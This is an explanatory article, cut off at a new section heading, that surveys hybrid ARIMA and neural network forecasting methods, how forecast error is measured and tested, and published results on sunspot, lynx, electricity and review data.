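# Hybrid ARIMA and neural network forecasting: does combining classical and neural models reliably improve predictions?

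## ARIMA, neural networks and how forecasts are judged

A hybrid forecasting model combines a classical statistical model with a neural network to predict the next values of a series. The classical model is most often ARIMA, a linear model that forecasters have used for decades on sales, prices, river flows and much else. The neural network is a flexible nonlinear function with many adjustable parameters. The usual argument for combining them is that real series mix linear and nonlinear patterns, so each model can capture patterns the other misses. Hundreds of papers report that hybrids forecast more accurately than either model alone. Sceptics attribute these gains to weak comparisons and small test sets. Much of the disagreement is about how forecasts are scored, so following it requires an understanding of scoring as well as of how each model produces a forecast.

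### Origins and horizons

A time series is a list of values in time order, usually equally spaced, such as daily sales or weekly flu cases. The forecast origin is the last value known when the forecast is made, and the horizon is how far ahead of the origin the predicted value lies. One-step forecasting predicts only the next value, and the true value becomes known before the next forecast is made. Multi-step forecasting predicts several values ahead without knowing the true values in between.

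A method can be good at forecasting one step ahead and poor at forecasting many steps ahead, or vice versa. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that recent ups and downs may dominate a one-step forecast but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season matter most. Two studies of hybrids discussed below, *Improving forecasting accuracy of time series data using a new ARIMA-ANN hybrid* (Büyükşahin and Ertekin, 2018) and *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids* (Taskaya-Temizel and Casey), tested only one-step forecasts.

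### ARIMA from its parts

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. An autoregression predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last few values. A moving-average term does the same with the last few forecast errors, so that if yesterday's forecast came out too low, today's may shift up. (Smoothing a series by averaging it unfortunately goes by the same name and is something else.)

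Both parts assume that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. A series with a trend is not stationary, but the changes from one value to the next often are. Replacing values with these changes, $y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$, is called differencing, and "integrated" in the name refers to undoing it afterwards. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, gives the example of Google's share price in 2015, which wanders while its daily changes look like noise around a fixed level.

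Put together, the model is an ARMA equation applied to the differenced series:

$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $c$ is a constant, the $\phi$ and $\theta$ are coefficients estimated from the data, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error at time $t$. The model assumes that the errors are white noise, meaning that they have zero mean and constant variance and are uncorrelated with one another. In ARIMA(p, d, q), p is the number of past values, d is the number of rounds of differencing and q is the number of past errors. Some authors, including Büyükşahin and Ertekin, write the error terms with minus signs, which flips the sign of each $\theta$ but doesn't otherwise change the model.

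Suppose a shop forecasts its daily sales using an ARIMA(1,1,1) model with no constant, $\phi = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.4$. It sold 100 units yesterday and 104 today, and the model had forecast 103 for today. The latest change is therefore 4 and the latest error is 1. The forecast change for tomorrow is 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.4, which gives a forecast of 106.4 units. Tomorrow's actual change and error aren't known yet, so the forecast for the day after uses 2.4 for the change and zero for the error. That gives a change of 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2 and a forecast of 107.6. The forecast for the third day is 108.2, and later forecasts level off towards 108.8.

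Suppose the shop sells 105 tomorrow. The residual, the actual value minus the prediction, is 105 − 106.4 = −1.4. In the most common kind of hybrid, the network is used only to predict this residual before the day is over.

### The random walk and the naive forecast

Set p and q to zero, keep one round of differencing and drop the constant. What remains of the equation is $y'_t = \varepsilon_t$, or

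$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

This is the random walk, or ARIMA(0,1,0). Since the next change is pure noise, the best forecast at any horizon is the last observed value, which forecasters call the naive forecast. No method has a real advantage over it on a true random walk, and Hewamalage and colleagues attribute any apparent win to chance. They list stock prices, wind speed and wind power among the series that come close to random walks, and write that good models usually improve on the naive forecast by small percentages on such series.

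They also warn that plots can mislead. A one-step naive forecast is the series shifted by one step, so on a chart it lies close to the actual line. Viewers notice the short horizontal distance between the two lines, but the error is the vertical distance. A chart of a hybrid's forecasts lying almost on top of the data is therefore very weak evidence of accuracy.

For seasonal series, SARIMA adds terms from one or more seasons earlier, such as the same month last year, and can also difference the series at that interval. If the year-on-year changes are white noise, the best forecast is the value one season earlier, called the seasonal naive forecast. For monthly sales with a December peak, this is a better benchmark than the ordinary naive forecast, which would predict December's sales for January.

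### Choosing the orders and checking what is left

OTexts describes the standard automatic procedure. The software first chooses d with a KPSS test, which assumes that the series is stationary. The software differences the series until the test no longer rejects that assumption. It then chooses p and q by minimising the corrected Akaike information criterion, $-2\log L + 2k + 2k(k+1)/(T-k-1)$, where $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the model, $k$ is the number of estimated parameters and $T$ is the number of observations. A better fit lowers the criterion, and extra parameters raise it.

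Candidate ARIMA models often perform almost equally well. For the exports of the Central African Republic, four different ARIMA models had almost the same score, and the chosen model's forecasts looked much like those of a random walk. On Australian sales of corticosteroid drugs, the chapter's sixteen candidate models had test errors between 0.0619 and 0.0668, a spread of about 8 per cent. So when a hybrid beats one ARIMA model by 5 per cent, a different ARIMA model might have done so too.

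After fitting the model, the forecaster checks whether the residuals are still correlated with their own past values. If they are, the model has missed something. The Ljung-Box test covers several of these correlations at once, and a large p-value means there is no significant evidence of any. But correlation measures only linear association, so residuals can pass the test and still contain a nonlinear pattern. The reason to add a neural network is that it might capture such a pattern.

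### What the network does

The multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network, can take exactly the inputs an autoregression takes, the last N values:

$$\hat{y}_t = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_j\, f\Big(w_{0j} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{ij}\, y_{t-i}\Big)$$

Each of the $H$ hidden units computes its own weighted sum of the past values and passes it through an S-shaped function $f$. The output is a weighted sum of the results. If $f$ were a straight line, the network would reduce to an ordinary autoregression, so it can model nonlinear relationships only because $f$ is curved. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many passes through the data to lower the error.

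That power requires more parameters. The ARIMA(1,1,1) above has two coefficients. One network that Taskaya-Temizel and Casey fitted to a US Census Bureau hardware series had fourteen lagged inputs and four hidden units, which makes 65 weights if one counts a constant for every unit. The series had 120 months. Validation and testing took up 24 of them, differencing one, and the first row of lags fourteen, which left 81 training examples. With so few examples, a network can easily memorise the noise in its training data (overfitting) and then forecast badly. Networks therefore work better with long series, or with many series at once.

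The random start also matters, because the search can settle in different places. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey trained each network from 30 random starts. On the hardware series, the network's error over the twelve test months averaged 35.70, with a standard deviation of 6.90 between starts, against 25.75 for a linear autoregression. The average error was therefore 39 per cent higher than the autoregression's, but the best run's error was 31 per cent lower. Which model appears better depends on whether one reports the average run or the best one, and nobody could have known in advance which run would be best.

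Researchers disagree about whether networks also need differenced data. Büyükşahin and Ertekin count it as an advantage of networks that they do not require a stationary series, but experiments suggest otherwise. Networks are poor at predicting values outside the range they were trained on, which they must do when a series has a trend. Hewamalage and colleagues show that machine-learning models without differencing fail on a steadily rising series. They add that differencing can be used with any method, so it should not count as a special strength of ARIMA. If a hybrid beats a network trained on raw, trending data, the reason may only be that the network's data was not differenced.

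The other network common in this literature is the LSTM (long short-term memory). It reads the series one value at a time and carries a set of memory cells along. At each step, learned switches called gates control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new input to add and how much to pass on to the output. In principle, it can retain information from far back in the series without anyone fixing the number of lags. It also needs more training data because it has many weights to fit. Even with a single input and 32 memory cells, it has 4,352 weights before the output layer.

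### Four ways to measure error

Suppose the shop's sales were 100 on the last day of the training data, and two methods make one-step forecasts for the next five days.

| Day | Actual | Naive forecast | Naive error | Model forecast | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 100 | 4 | 103 | 1 |
| 2 | 102 | 104 | −2 | 103 | −1 |
| 3 | 108 | 102 | 6 | 106 | 2 |
| 4 | 110 | 108 | 2 | 109 | 1 |
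| 5 | 105 | 110 | −5 | 114 | −9 |

The common measures boil these errors down as follows.

| Measure | How to compute it | Naive | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | mean of the absolute errors | 3.80 | 2.80 |
| RMSE | square root of the mean squared error | 4.12 | 4.20 |
| MAPE | mean of absolute error ÷ actual value, in per cent | 3.59% | 2.65% |
| MASE | MAE ÷ MAE of the naive forecast on the same days | 1.00 | 0.74 |

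The model does better on three measures and worse on RMSE, because squaring gives its one bad day so much weight. Both results are valid, since minimising squared error steers a forecast towards the mean of the possible outcomes, while minimising absolute error steers it towards the median. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that train only their own method on absolute error and all its rivals on squared error, then score everything by MAE, which gives their own method an unfair advantage.

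Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is popular because percentages are easy to understand, but it is unreliable when actual values are near zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, demonstrate this with Walt Disney's monthly stock returns, which include zeros and negative numbers that make the percentage error infinite or meaningless. They proposed replacing MAPE with mean absolute scaled error (MASE).

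Unlike the version in the table, theirs divides the forecast error by the one-step naive error within the training data. If the shop's sales had moved by only 2.5 units a day during training, the model would score 2.80 ÷ 2.5 = 1.12 and the naive forecast 1.52. The model would score above 1 despite having a much lower error than the naive forecast, because sales moved more on the test days than in training. Büyükşahin and Ertekin instead scale by the changes among the evaluated points themselves, which would give 0.75 here. A MASE above 1 shows that a model did worse than the naive forecast only if both were tested on the same data at the same horizon, and MASE figures from different papers often cannot be compared.

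### Testing on data the model has not seen

A model nearly always looks more accurate on the data used to fit it than on new data. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, notes that a model's "fitted" values are often not true forecasts, because its parameters are estimated from the whole sample, including later values. In an example from OTexts, an ARIMA model of Australian cement production had an RMSE of 100 on its training data and 216 on the quarters that followed. Part of that gap arises because the training errors are one-step errors, while the test forecasts reached ten quarters ahead. The gap is still large given that the model's residuals had passed their checks.

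Forecasters therefore split a series in time order. They estimate the weights on the training data, then use the validation data that follow to choose settings such as the number of lags or hidden units. The test data come last and should play no part in any choice. ARIMA often needs no validation set because forecasters can choose its settings with the information criterion, which leaves more data for estimation when the series is short.

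Svetunkov (2025) observes in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model come out ahead in a single test period. Rolling-origin evaluation instead repeats the test from many dates. With 100 observations and a horizon of three, the forecaster fits the model on the first 80, forecasts 81 to 83, moves the origin to 81, forecasts 82 to 84, and so on. This gives eighteen forecasts at each horizon, compared with one from a single origin. At every origin, the model may use only what was known by then. A later section covers breaches of this rule, known as data leakage.

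How often forecasters refit a model depends on habit and computing time. ARIMA users normally re-estimate the model at each forecast origin, while neural network users more often train once, feed in new values as they arrive, and retrain only occasionally.

### Could the difference be luck?

The Diebold-Mariano test takes two sets of forecasts of the same values and works on the difference in their losses, $d_t$, period by period. Its statistic is the average difference divided by an estimate of that average's standard error:

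$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\hat{V}/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts and $\hat{V}$ estimates the variance of the differences, allowing for correlation between neighbouring ones. In large samples, a value beyond about ±1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

In the shop example, with absolute error as the loss, the naive forecast's loss minus the model's is 3, 1, 4, 1 and −4. The average is 1. The variance, without the allowance for correlation, is 7.6, so the statistic is 1 ÷ √(7.6/5), or 0.81. The model's MAE is 26 per cent lower than the naive forecast's, but over five days that difference is far from distinguishable from luck. Five points are far too few for the test to mean much, but some studies in this field use test sets of only a dozen. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey used twelve months to match an earlier study, and conceded that this was less than ideal.

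The test is less reliable for multi-step forecasts. One surprise can affect several forecasts in a row, so their errors are correlated and the test depends more heavily on its correction for that correlation. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that the estimated variance is often negative at realistic sample sizes, so the test statistic, which requires its square root, cannot be computed. The test also compares only two forecasts at a time. Testing a hybrid against each of ten rivals requires a stricter significance threshold, because each additional test raises the chance of a "significant" win by accident.

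### Three things called "hybrid"

In a residual hybrid, ARIMA makes a forecast and then a neural network trained on ARIMA's past residuals predicts the error in it. For the shop, ARIMA forecasts 106.4 and the network predicts that this will be 0.9 too high, so the hybrid forecast is 105.5. G. Peter Zhang proposed this design in 2003, and most papers on ARIMA-network hybrids follow it or vary it. Büyükşahin and Ertekin, for example, pass an ARIMA forecast, a leftover component and the past values to a network that produces the final figure, instead of adding a correction to ARIMA's forecast. When a correction is added, it helps only if the network's predicted residual is closer to the true residual than zero is.

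In a forecast combination, by contrast, ARIMA and the network each forecast the whole series separately, and the forecaster averages the results, perhaps with weights. If the network's own forecast for tomorrow is 104, the simple average with ARIMA's 106.4 is 105.2. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey call this an ensemble and say its purpose is to insure against having picked the wrong model. It does not require the series to split into linear and nonlinear parts.

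A jointly trained hybrid also has statistical and neural parts, but one training procedure adjusts the coefficients of the first and the weights of the second together to minimise a single loss. In a residual hybrid, ARIMA's coefficients are fixed before the network's training starts, so ARIMA has already fitted everything it can, including some noise, and the network is trained on the residuals. Joint training can produce coefficients that would give a worse forecast on their own but a better one when combined with the network.

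## The case for letting a network correct ARIMA

Proponents of residual hybrids use ARIMA for the linear part of a series and a neural network for whatever remains, so that each model compensates for the other's weakness. ARIMA's forecast is a weighted sum of past values and past errors, so it cannot represent a series that behaves one way when it is high and another way when it is low. A neural network can, but it has to learn everything from the data, including the linear part that ARIMA captures with a few coefficients. With only one or two hundred observations, it often learns that part poorly.

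This division makes sense if real series contain both kinds of pattern. Sunspot numbers are a common example, and *Forecasting Sunspot Cycles* describes both a linear and a nonlinear component in them. Forecasters also rarely know what process produced their data. Büyükşahin and Ertekin cite several studies in which linear models did better than networks and several with the opposite result, and argue that no single model suits every series.

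In principle, the correction should also do no harm. If $e$ is ARIMA's error and $\hat{e}$ is the network's prediction of it, the hybrid's mean squared error (MSE) is

$$E[(e-\hat{e})^2] = E[e^2] - 2E[e\hat{e}] + E[\hat{e}^2]$$

If the network finds no pattern and predicts zero, the last two terms vanish and ARIMA's forecast is unchanged. If it finds a real pattern, the middle term lowers the error. With the best scaling, the correction lowers the MSE by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predicted and actual residuals. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the MSE by 25 per cent, but one of 0.2 lowers it by only 4 per cent. However, a network trained on a short stretch of pure noise rarely predicts zero. If its corrections are unrelated to the true residuals, the middle term is zero and the last term makes the forecast worse.

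### An early seasonal hybrid

Researchers were already combining ARIMA with neural networks in the 1990s. Tseng, Yu and Tzeng (2002), in *Combining neural network model with seasonal time series ARIMA model*, list three earlier attempts, on traffic flow, Taiwan's stock index and equipment reliability. None dealt with seasonal data, so Tseng, Yu and Tzeng built a hybrid around SARIMA. Their network takes SARIMA's forecast and residual for the same month and outputs the final forecast.

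Next month's residual is not yet known, so Tseng and colleagues replace it with a weighted average of the residuals from the same month in earlier years, giving the latest year the most weight. In training, however, the network is given the true residual. The forecast plus the true residual equals the value the network has to predict, so it need only learn to add its two inputs. This probably explains why the hybrid's MSE on five years of Taiwanese machinery production was about 6,700 in training and about 536,000 on the test months.

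Using five years of data, Tseng and colleagues' hybrid had an MAE of 592 on the test months, compared with 817 for SARIMA, but their t-test found no significant difference between the two models. The test covered only eleven months, because they left out December 1996, when production was exceptionally high. A network that received only SARIMA's forecast, without the residual, did almost as well as the full hybrid, with an MAE of 613.

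Their stronger evidence concerns short series. When they cut the data to three years, SARIMA's MAE rose to 1,874 while the hybrid's was 547, and this time the difference was significant. Ordinary and seasonal differencing had left SARIMA with only 23 usable values out of 36. On a second series, monthly soft-drink sales, the hybrid's MAE was 2.3 and SARIMA's was 12.2. The hybrid helped most where SARIMA did badly. This fits the proponents' case, but it leaves open whether a simpler classical model would have forecast better from three years of data.

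### Zhang's method, step by step

*Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model* (Zhang, 2003) introduced the standard version of this method, which has five steps.

1. Assume that each value is the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part, $y_t = L_t + N_t$.
2. Fit ARIMA to the series and take its forecast, $\hat{L}_t$, as the estimate of the linear part.
3. Compute the residuals, $e_t = y_t - \hat{L}_t$.
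4. Train a network to predict each residual from the $n$ residuals before it, $\hat{N}_t = f(e_{t-1}, \dots, e_{t-n})$.
5. Add the two forecasts, $\hat{y}_t = \hat{L}_t + \hat{N}_t$.

Nobody observes $L_t$ and $N_t$ separately, so in practice the hybrid method uses the ARIMA forecast as the linear part and the residual, including the noise, as the nonlinear part.

The shop from the previous section can illustrate steps 4 and 5. ARIMA forecasts 106.4 units for tomorrow. Today's residual was 1, and suppose that yesterday's was 2.5. A small trained network with two hidden units, using the S-shaped function tanh, might compute

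$$h_1 = \tanh(0.4 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2.5) = \tanh(0.9) = 0.716$$

$$h_2 = \tanh(0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2.5) = \tanh(-0.4) = -0.380$$

$$\hat{N} = -1.0 \times 0.716 + 0.5 \times (-0.380) = -0.906$$

The hybrid forecast is therefore 106.4 − 0.9 = 105.5 units. The shop then sells 105, so ARIMA's forecast was 1.4 units too high and the hybrid's was 0.5 too high. If the shop had sold more than 105.95 units, the midpoint of the two forecasts, the correction would have increased the error.

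The network's response is nonlinear. If both residuals had been twice as large, the correction would have grown only from −0.9 to −1.3, whereas a linear model without a constant would have doubled it. The next day, the network's newest input is ARIMA's residual of −1.4, not the hybrid's error of −0.5, because the network was trained on ARIMA's residuals.

Forecasting two days ahead is harder because tomorrow's residual is unknown, so the network has to use its own prediction of −0.9 instead. After a few more steps, all its inputs are earlier predictions. The method is therefore best suited to forecasting one step ahead.

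Forecasters no longer need to program the five steps above, because Ramasubramanian and Ray wrote a package for the statistical software R that fits Zhang's hybrid with one command. The package also checks whether the data are suitable for a hybrid, which the five steps do not.

### Sunspots, lynx and the pound

Zhang tested the method on three well-known series: the yearly number of sunspots from 1700 to 1987, the yearly number of lynx trapped in the Mackenzie River district of Canada from 1821 to 1934, and the weekly pound-dollar exchange rate from 1980 to 1993. The test sets were the last 67 years, 14 years and 52 weeks, respectively. According to Büyükşahin and Ertekin, the hybrid was more accurate than either ARIMA or the network alone on all three.

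Atesongun and Gulsen (2024), in *A Hybrid Forecasting Structure Based on Arima and Artificial Neural Network Models*, quote Zhang's MSE as 280.2 for sunspots and 0.0172 for lynx. For the exchange rate, *time series forecasting using a hybrid arima and ann models*, a reader's blog post on Kompasiana, reports that the hybrid and the network both forecast much more accurately than a random walk over one month. But a month of weekly data is only four or five points, and if the network alone did about as well as the hybrid, adding ARIMA can't have contributed much.

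Büyükşahin and Ertekin later reran the comparison on the same test periods, running every method that involved a network 50 times and averaging the results. On sunspots, ARIMA had an MSE of 307.0, the network 353.1 and Zhang's hybrid 289.3, about 6 per cent lower than ARIMA. The hybrid's MAE was about 2 per cent lower than ARIMA's, at 13.14 against 13.37.

The gain on lynx was larger. ARIMA's MSE was 0.0231, the network's 0.0241 and the hybrid's 0.0173, a quarter lower than ARIMA's. The errors are in base-10 logarithms, so the MAE corresponds to a typical miss of about 26 per cent for the hybrid and 32 per cent for ARIMA. That would be a useful improvement if it held up, but lynx numbers rise and fall in a cycle of about ten years, so the fourteen test years cover less than one and a half cycles.

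The network's poor result on the lynx series may also reflect how Büyükşahin and Ertekin built it. Kajitani, Hipel and McLeod (2005), in *Forecasting Nonlinear Time Series with Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, found that networks without ARIMA forecast the same series very well. A hybrid that beats Büyükşahin and Ertekin's network might therefore not beat a better-built one.

The rerun also included a newer series, 581 daily averages of Turkish electricity prices. On this series, Zhang's hybrid had an MSE 9 per cent lower than ARIMA's and 4 per cent lower than the network's. The hybrid's mean absolute scaled error was 0.999, so its average error was almost the same size as the average day-to-day change in price. A later section discusses the questions about testing raised by the rerun's exchange-rate results.

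Chang, Huang and Lo (2025), in *Boosted hybrid method for non-stationary data analysis*, rebuilt Zhang's hybrid for the same 67 sunspot years and got an MSE of 301.7. The originally published MSE was 280.2, and the earlier rerun produced 289.3. These three results for nominally the same method on the same data differ by up to 8 per cent, more than the 6 per cent by which the hybrid beat ARIMA in the earlier rerun. The sunspot result is therefore weak evidence for the hybrid, though all three figures are below ARIMA's 307.0.

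### Relaxing the assumptions

Zhang's method assumes that a series is the sum of a linear and a nonlinear part, that ARIMA's forecast is a good estimate of the linear part, and that the nonlinear part can be predicted from the residuals alone. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey showed that hybrids can do worse than their components, and proponents have mostly responded to such results by relaxing one or more of these assumptions.

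Mehdi Khashei and Mehdi Bijari dropped the assumption of a sum. In their design, ARIMA's forecast, its past residuals and the past values of the series all go into one network, which produces the final forecast:

$$\hat{y}_t = f(e_{t-1}, \dots, e_{t-n}, \hat{L}_t, y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-m})$$

This network can learn a nonlinear effect that is proportional to the linear part, such as a tenth of it, rather than a fixed amount. It can also learn to add a correction to $\hat{L}_t$, so Zhang's hybrid is a special case of it. When the relationship is purely multiplicative, taking logarithms turns it into a sum, so no new model is needed. The more general method needs a larger network. The version that Chang and colleagues fitted to sunspots had 24 inputs and 24 hidden units, which makes 625 weights if every unit has a constant, for 221 years of training data.

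C. Narendra Babu and B. Eswara Reddy kept the sum but stopped relying on ARIMA to separate the two parts. They first smooth the series with a moving average of its latest values:

$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=t-s+1}^{t} y_i, \qquad r_t = y_t - \ell_t$$

ARIMA forecasts the smooth part $\ell_t$, a network forecasts the rough part $r_t$, and the hybrid adds the two forecasts. The window length $s$ is chosen so that the smooth part's kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, is close to 3, as it is for a normal distribution. This gives ARIMA a steadier series to work with. But a series can be smooth without being linear, or rough without being nonlinear, so the filter doesn't really separate linear from nonlinear patterns.

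Büyükşahin and Ertekin combined these two ideas. Their network produces the final forecast, as in Khashei and Bijari's design, but ARIMA forecasts only the smooth part of the series. They choose the smoothing window so that this part passes a test for stationarity.

The table gives the MSE of each design on the same 67 years of sunspot data and 14 years of lynx data. Atesongun and Gulsen quote the "original" figures, and Khashei and Bijari have two because they published two versions. The 2018 figures come from Büyükşahin and Ertekin, and the 2025 figures come from Chang and colleagues.

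| Method | Sunspots, original | Sunspots, 2018 | Sunspots, 2025 | Lynx, original | Lynx, 2018 | Lynx, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA alone | – | 307.0 | – | – | 0.0231 | – |
| Network alone | – | 353.1 | – | – | 0.0241 | – |
| ARIMA plus residual network | 280.2 | 289.3 | 301.7 | 0.0172 | 0.0173 | 0.0137 |
| Khashei and Bijari's design | 234.2, 218.6 | 205.1 | 297.6 | 0.0136, 0.0100 | 0.0175 | 0.0174 |
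| Babu and Reddy's design | – | 239.9 | 302.5 | – | 0.0189 | 0.0177 |
| Smoothing, then a final network | – | 194.3 | 206.4 | – | 0.0162 | 0.0163 |

The 2018 column for sunspots supports the proponents well. Every relaxation of the assumptions improved on the plain residual hybrid, and the best design had an MSE 37 per cent lower than ARIMA's. Most of that advantage is gone in the 2025 column. The MSE of Khashei and Bijari's design rose 45 per cent, from 205.1 to 297.6, and Babu and Reddy's design did no better than the plain residual hybrid. Only the design that smooths first and ends with a network did well on sunspots in both columns.

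On the lynx data, the ranking of the designs changes from column to column. The plain residual hybrid was the worst in the original papers, close to the best in 2018 and the best in 2025. The test set has only fourteen points, which is too few to rank designs this similar.

Part of the disagreement arises because the reruns used slightly different models. On lynx, the 2018 rerun used twelve lags in ARIMA and the 2025 rerun used eleven. The networks also differed in size, and Chang and colleagues themselves suspect overfitting. They tried to improve each design with boosting, which trains several networks in turn and gives more weight to the points that earlier ones got wrong. On sunspots, boosting raised the test MSE of all four designs. It had looked better in validation, where the boosted version of Babu and Reddy's design came second of eight. On the test years, that version's MSE was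 313.0, higher than ARIMA's 307.0 in the earlier rerun.

### Other ways of joining the models

Atesongun and Gulsen question whether ARIMA's residuals are purely nonlinear, since ARIMA may also leave some linear pattern behind. They sort the residuals into large underestimates, large overestimates and small errors, then train one network on the underestimates and another on the overestimates. They apply whichever correction works best on the training data, or none.

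Over 15 test years of Turkish wheat yields, this hybrid had an MSE of 212, compared with 348 for a network alone and 375 for ARIMA alone. ARIMA was a random walk here, so the hybrid clearly beat the naive forecast. Over 24 test hours of hourly electricity prices in New South Wales, the hybrid's MSE was 14.8. The paper quotes earlier results on the same prices, including 27.0 for Zhang's hybrid and 22.4 for a network alone, so adding ARIMA in the standard way had increased the network's error by about 20 per cent.

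Panja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic AutoRegressive Neural Networks for Accurate Long-range Forecasting*, leave ARIMA's forecast out altogether. Their model, PARNN, gives a network only ARIMA's past errors and the past values of the series:

$$\hat{y}_t = f(e_{t-1}, \dots, e_{t-l}, y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-m})$$

ARIMA's equation uses the same inputs, so PARNN is roughly ARIMA with a network in place of the weighted sum. Panja and colleagues choose the numbers of lags, $m$ and $l$, on validation data and average the forecasts of 500 networks to reduce the effect of random starting weights. To forecast several steps ahead, they feed the model's forecasts back in as inputs. They also simulate 1,000 possible futures to get a range around each forecast.

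They compared PARNN with thirteen other methods on twelve series, including share prices, disease incidence, exchange rates and tourism. At the longest horizons, such as 52 weeks for weekly data and 24 months for monthly data, PARNN had the lowest scaled error on eleven of the twelve. This evidence is broader than the sunspot and lynx results, and the horizons are much longer. But it rests on one test period per series at each horizon, and three of the series are share prices of large American technology companies over the same two years, which tend to move together.

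The reason for PARNN's success also varies. On Google's share price, its scaled error was 2.83, but the same kind of network without ARIMA's errors as an input scored 2.87, so the ARIMA part contributed almost nothing. On British unemployment, PARNN scored 1.47 and ARIMA 9.23, but exponential smoothing, a simple classical method that gives recent values more weight, scored 1.67. On tourism, PARNN did worse than ARIMA, scoring 0.77 against 0.69, although Panja and colleagues write that PARNN is "generally guaranteed" to do no worse than either of its components.

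The same experiment included Zhang's hybrid, the standard residual hybrid. At the longest horizons, a year or two ahead, its scaled error was within 3 per cent of plain ARIMA's on all twelve series, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. This is what one would expect if the correction fades once the network has no more real residuals to use.

The standard design fits ARIMA first, so nonlinear patterns may distort its coefficients. The order can also be reversed, so that the network forecasts the series and ARIMA models the network's residuals. This suits a series whose main pattern is nonlinear. But if the network overfits, its training residuals will be much smaller than its errors on new data, and ARIMA will be fitted to residuals that don't represent those errors.

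All these designs run in series, with one model working on the output of another. The forecast combinations in the previous section run models in parallel, and series-parallel designs do both. One by S. Hua, for forecasting the gross domestic product of China or any other country, takes a weighted average of the forecasts from ARIMA and a neural network. It then trains a second network on the weighted average of their residuals and adds that network's prediction to the averaged forecast. This hedges against a poor choice of first model, but each extra stage adds more to estimate from economic series that are often short.

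*A hybrid ETS-ANN model for time series forecasting* questions the premise, shared by all these designs, that a series has both a linear and a nonlinear part. It starts from the possibility that a real series may be purely one or the other, which would leave a second model nothing to forecast. It pairs a network with exponential smoothing instead of ARIMA.

### A review in which hybrids almost always won

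The broadest claim for hybrids comes from *Hybrid Forecasting Methods*, a systematic review by Sina and colleagues (2023). They searched several databases for studies from 2019 to 2022 that combined a statistical model with a neural network. They found 1,435 records, kept 21 studies and concluded that the hybrid was more accurate than its component models in all 21. The table shows the root mean squared errors they give for nine of these studies.

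| What the study forecast | ARIMA or SARIMA | Network | Hybrid | Hybrid against the better single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis in Lianyungang, China | 0.2553 | – | 0.2805 | 10% higher |
| Tourist arrivals in Macau | 2,598.5 | 3,799.8 | 2,524.6 | 3% lower |
| Haemorrhagic fever in China | 220.6 | 202.2 | 196.5 | 3% lower |
| Inflation in emerging economies | 0.00283 | 0.00553 | 0.00272 | 4% lower |
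| Exchange rates | 0.0222 | 0.0155 | 0.0143 | 8% lower |
| Housing sales in Turkey | 16.7 | 21.8 | 13.3 | 21% lower |
| Electricity load | 29.4 | 36.0 | 17.6 | 40% lower |
| Cancer patients in Ibb, Yemen | 1.252 | 0.896 | 0.453 | 49% lower |
| Groundwater depth in north-west China | 0.0500 | 0.0797 | 0.0136 | 73% lower |

Sina and colleagues write that the hybrid did better in the tuberculosis study, but the errors they print are higher for the hybrid, including a percentage error of 8.9 against 5.7. Either they swapped the numbers or the hybrid won in only 20 of the 21 studies. Another entry, on reservoir levels in India, lists a mean absolute percentage error of 34,323 for the winning hybrid. That suggests values close to zero or a mistake in the units, and the figure doesn't show a good forecast in either case.

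The 20 wins out of 21 are less impressive because they don't come from a fair sample of attempts to use hybrids. Sina and colleagues excluded studies that did not propose a hybrid, so the researchers behind nearly every paper they kept had a new method to promote. Researchers whose hybrid did worse than ARIMA would have had little reason to write it up, and journals little reason to publish it. On a short test set, a useless correction will lower the error fairly often by luck. If only those lucky cases are published, a review of published papers will find that hybrids always win.

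The review does little to correct for this. Sina and colleagues did not assess the risk of bias in any study, arguing that the studies used different data and that computer science does not usually require such an assessment. They did include only types of hybrid that several studies had tried separately, which guards against relying on one unusual result but not against researchers' tendency to publish successes. They also compared each hybrid only with its own components. A hybrid of two poorly tuned models can beat both and still have a higher error than a naive forecast.

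The size of the gains is more informative than the number of wins. Across the 21 studies, the median reduction in error against the better single model is about a fifth. That is large for forecasting, and luck on short test sets probably does not explain all of it. But the gains range from about 3 per cent to more than 70 per cent, so it is doubtful that one mechanism produced them all. The smallest gains could easily disappear with a different ARIMA model or test period. Sina and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are often small and suggest adding Diebold-Mariano tests in future work.

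The two largest reductions, 73 per cent for groundwater and 61 per cent for ground-level ozone in Shenzhen, come from studies that split the series with wavelets before forecasting the pieces. If researchers split the whole series, including the test period, information about the future can leak into the inputs. The ozone hybrid also combined an LSTM with another machine-learning method and did not use ARIMA, so its gain is not evidence that a network can usefully correct ARIMA.

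## The case that a well-tuned single model is enough

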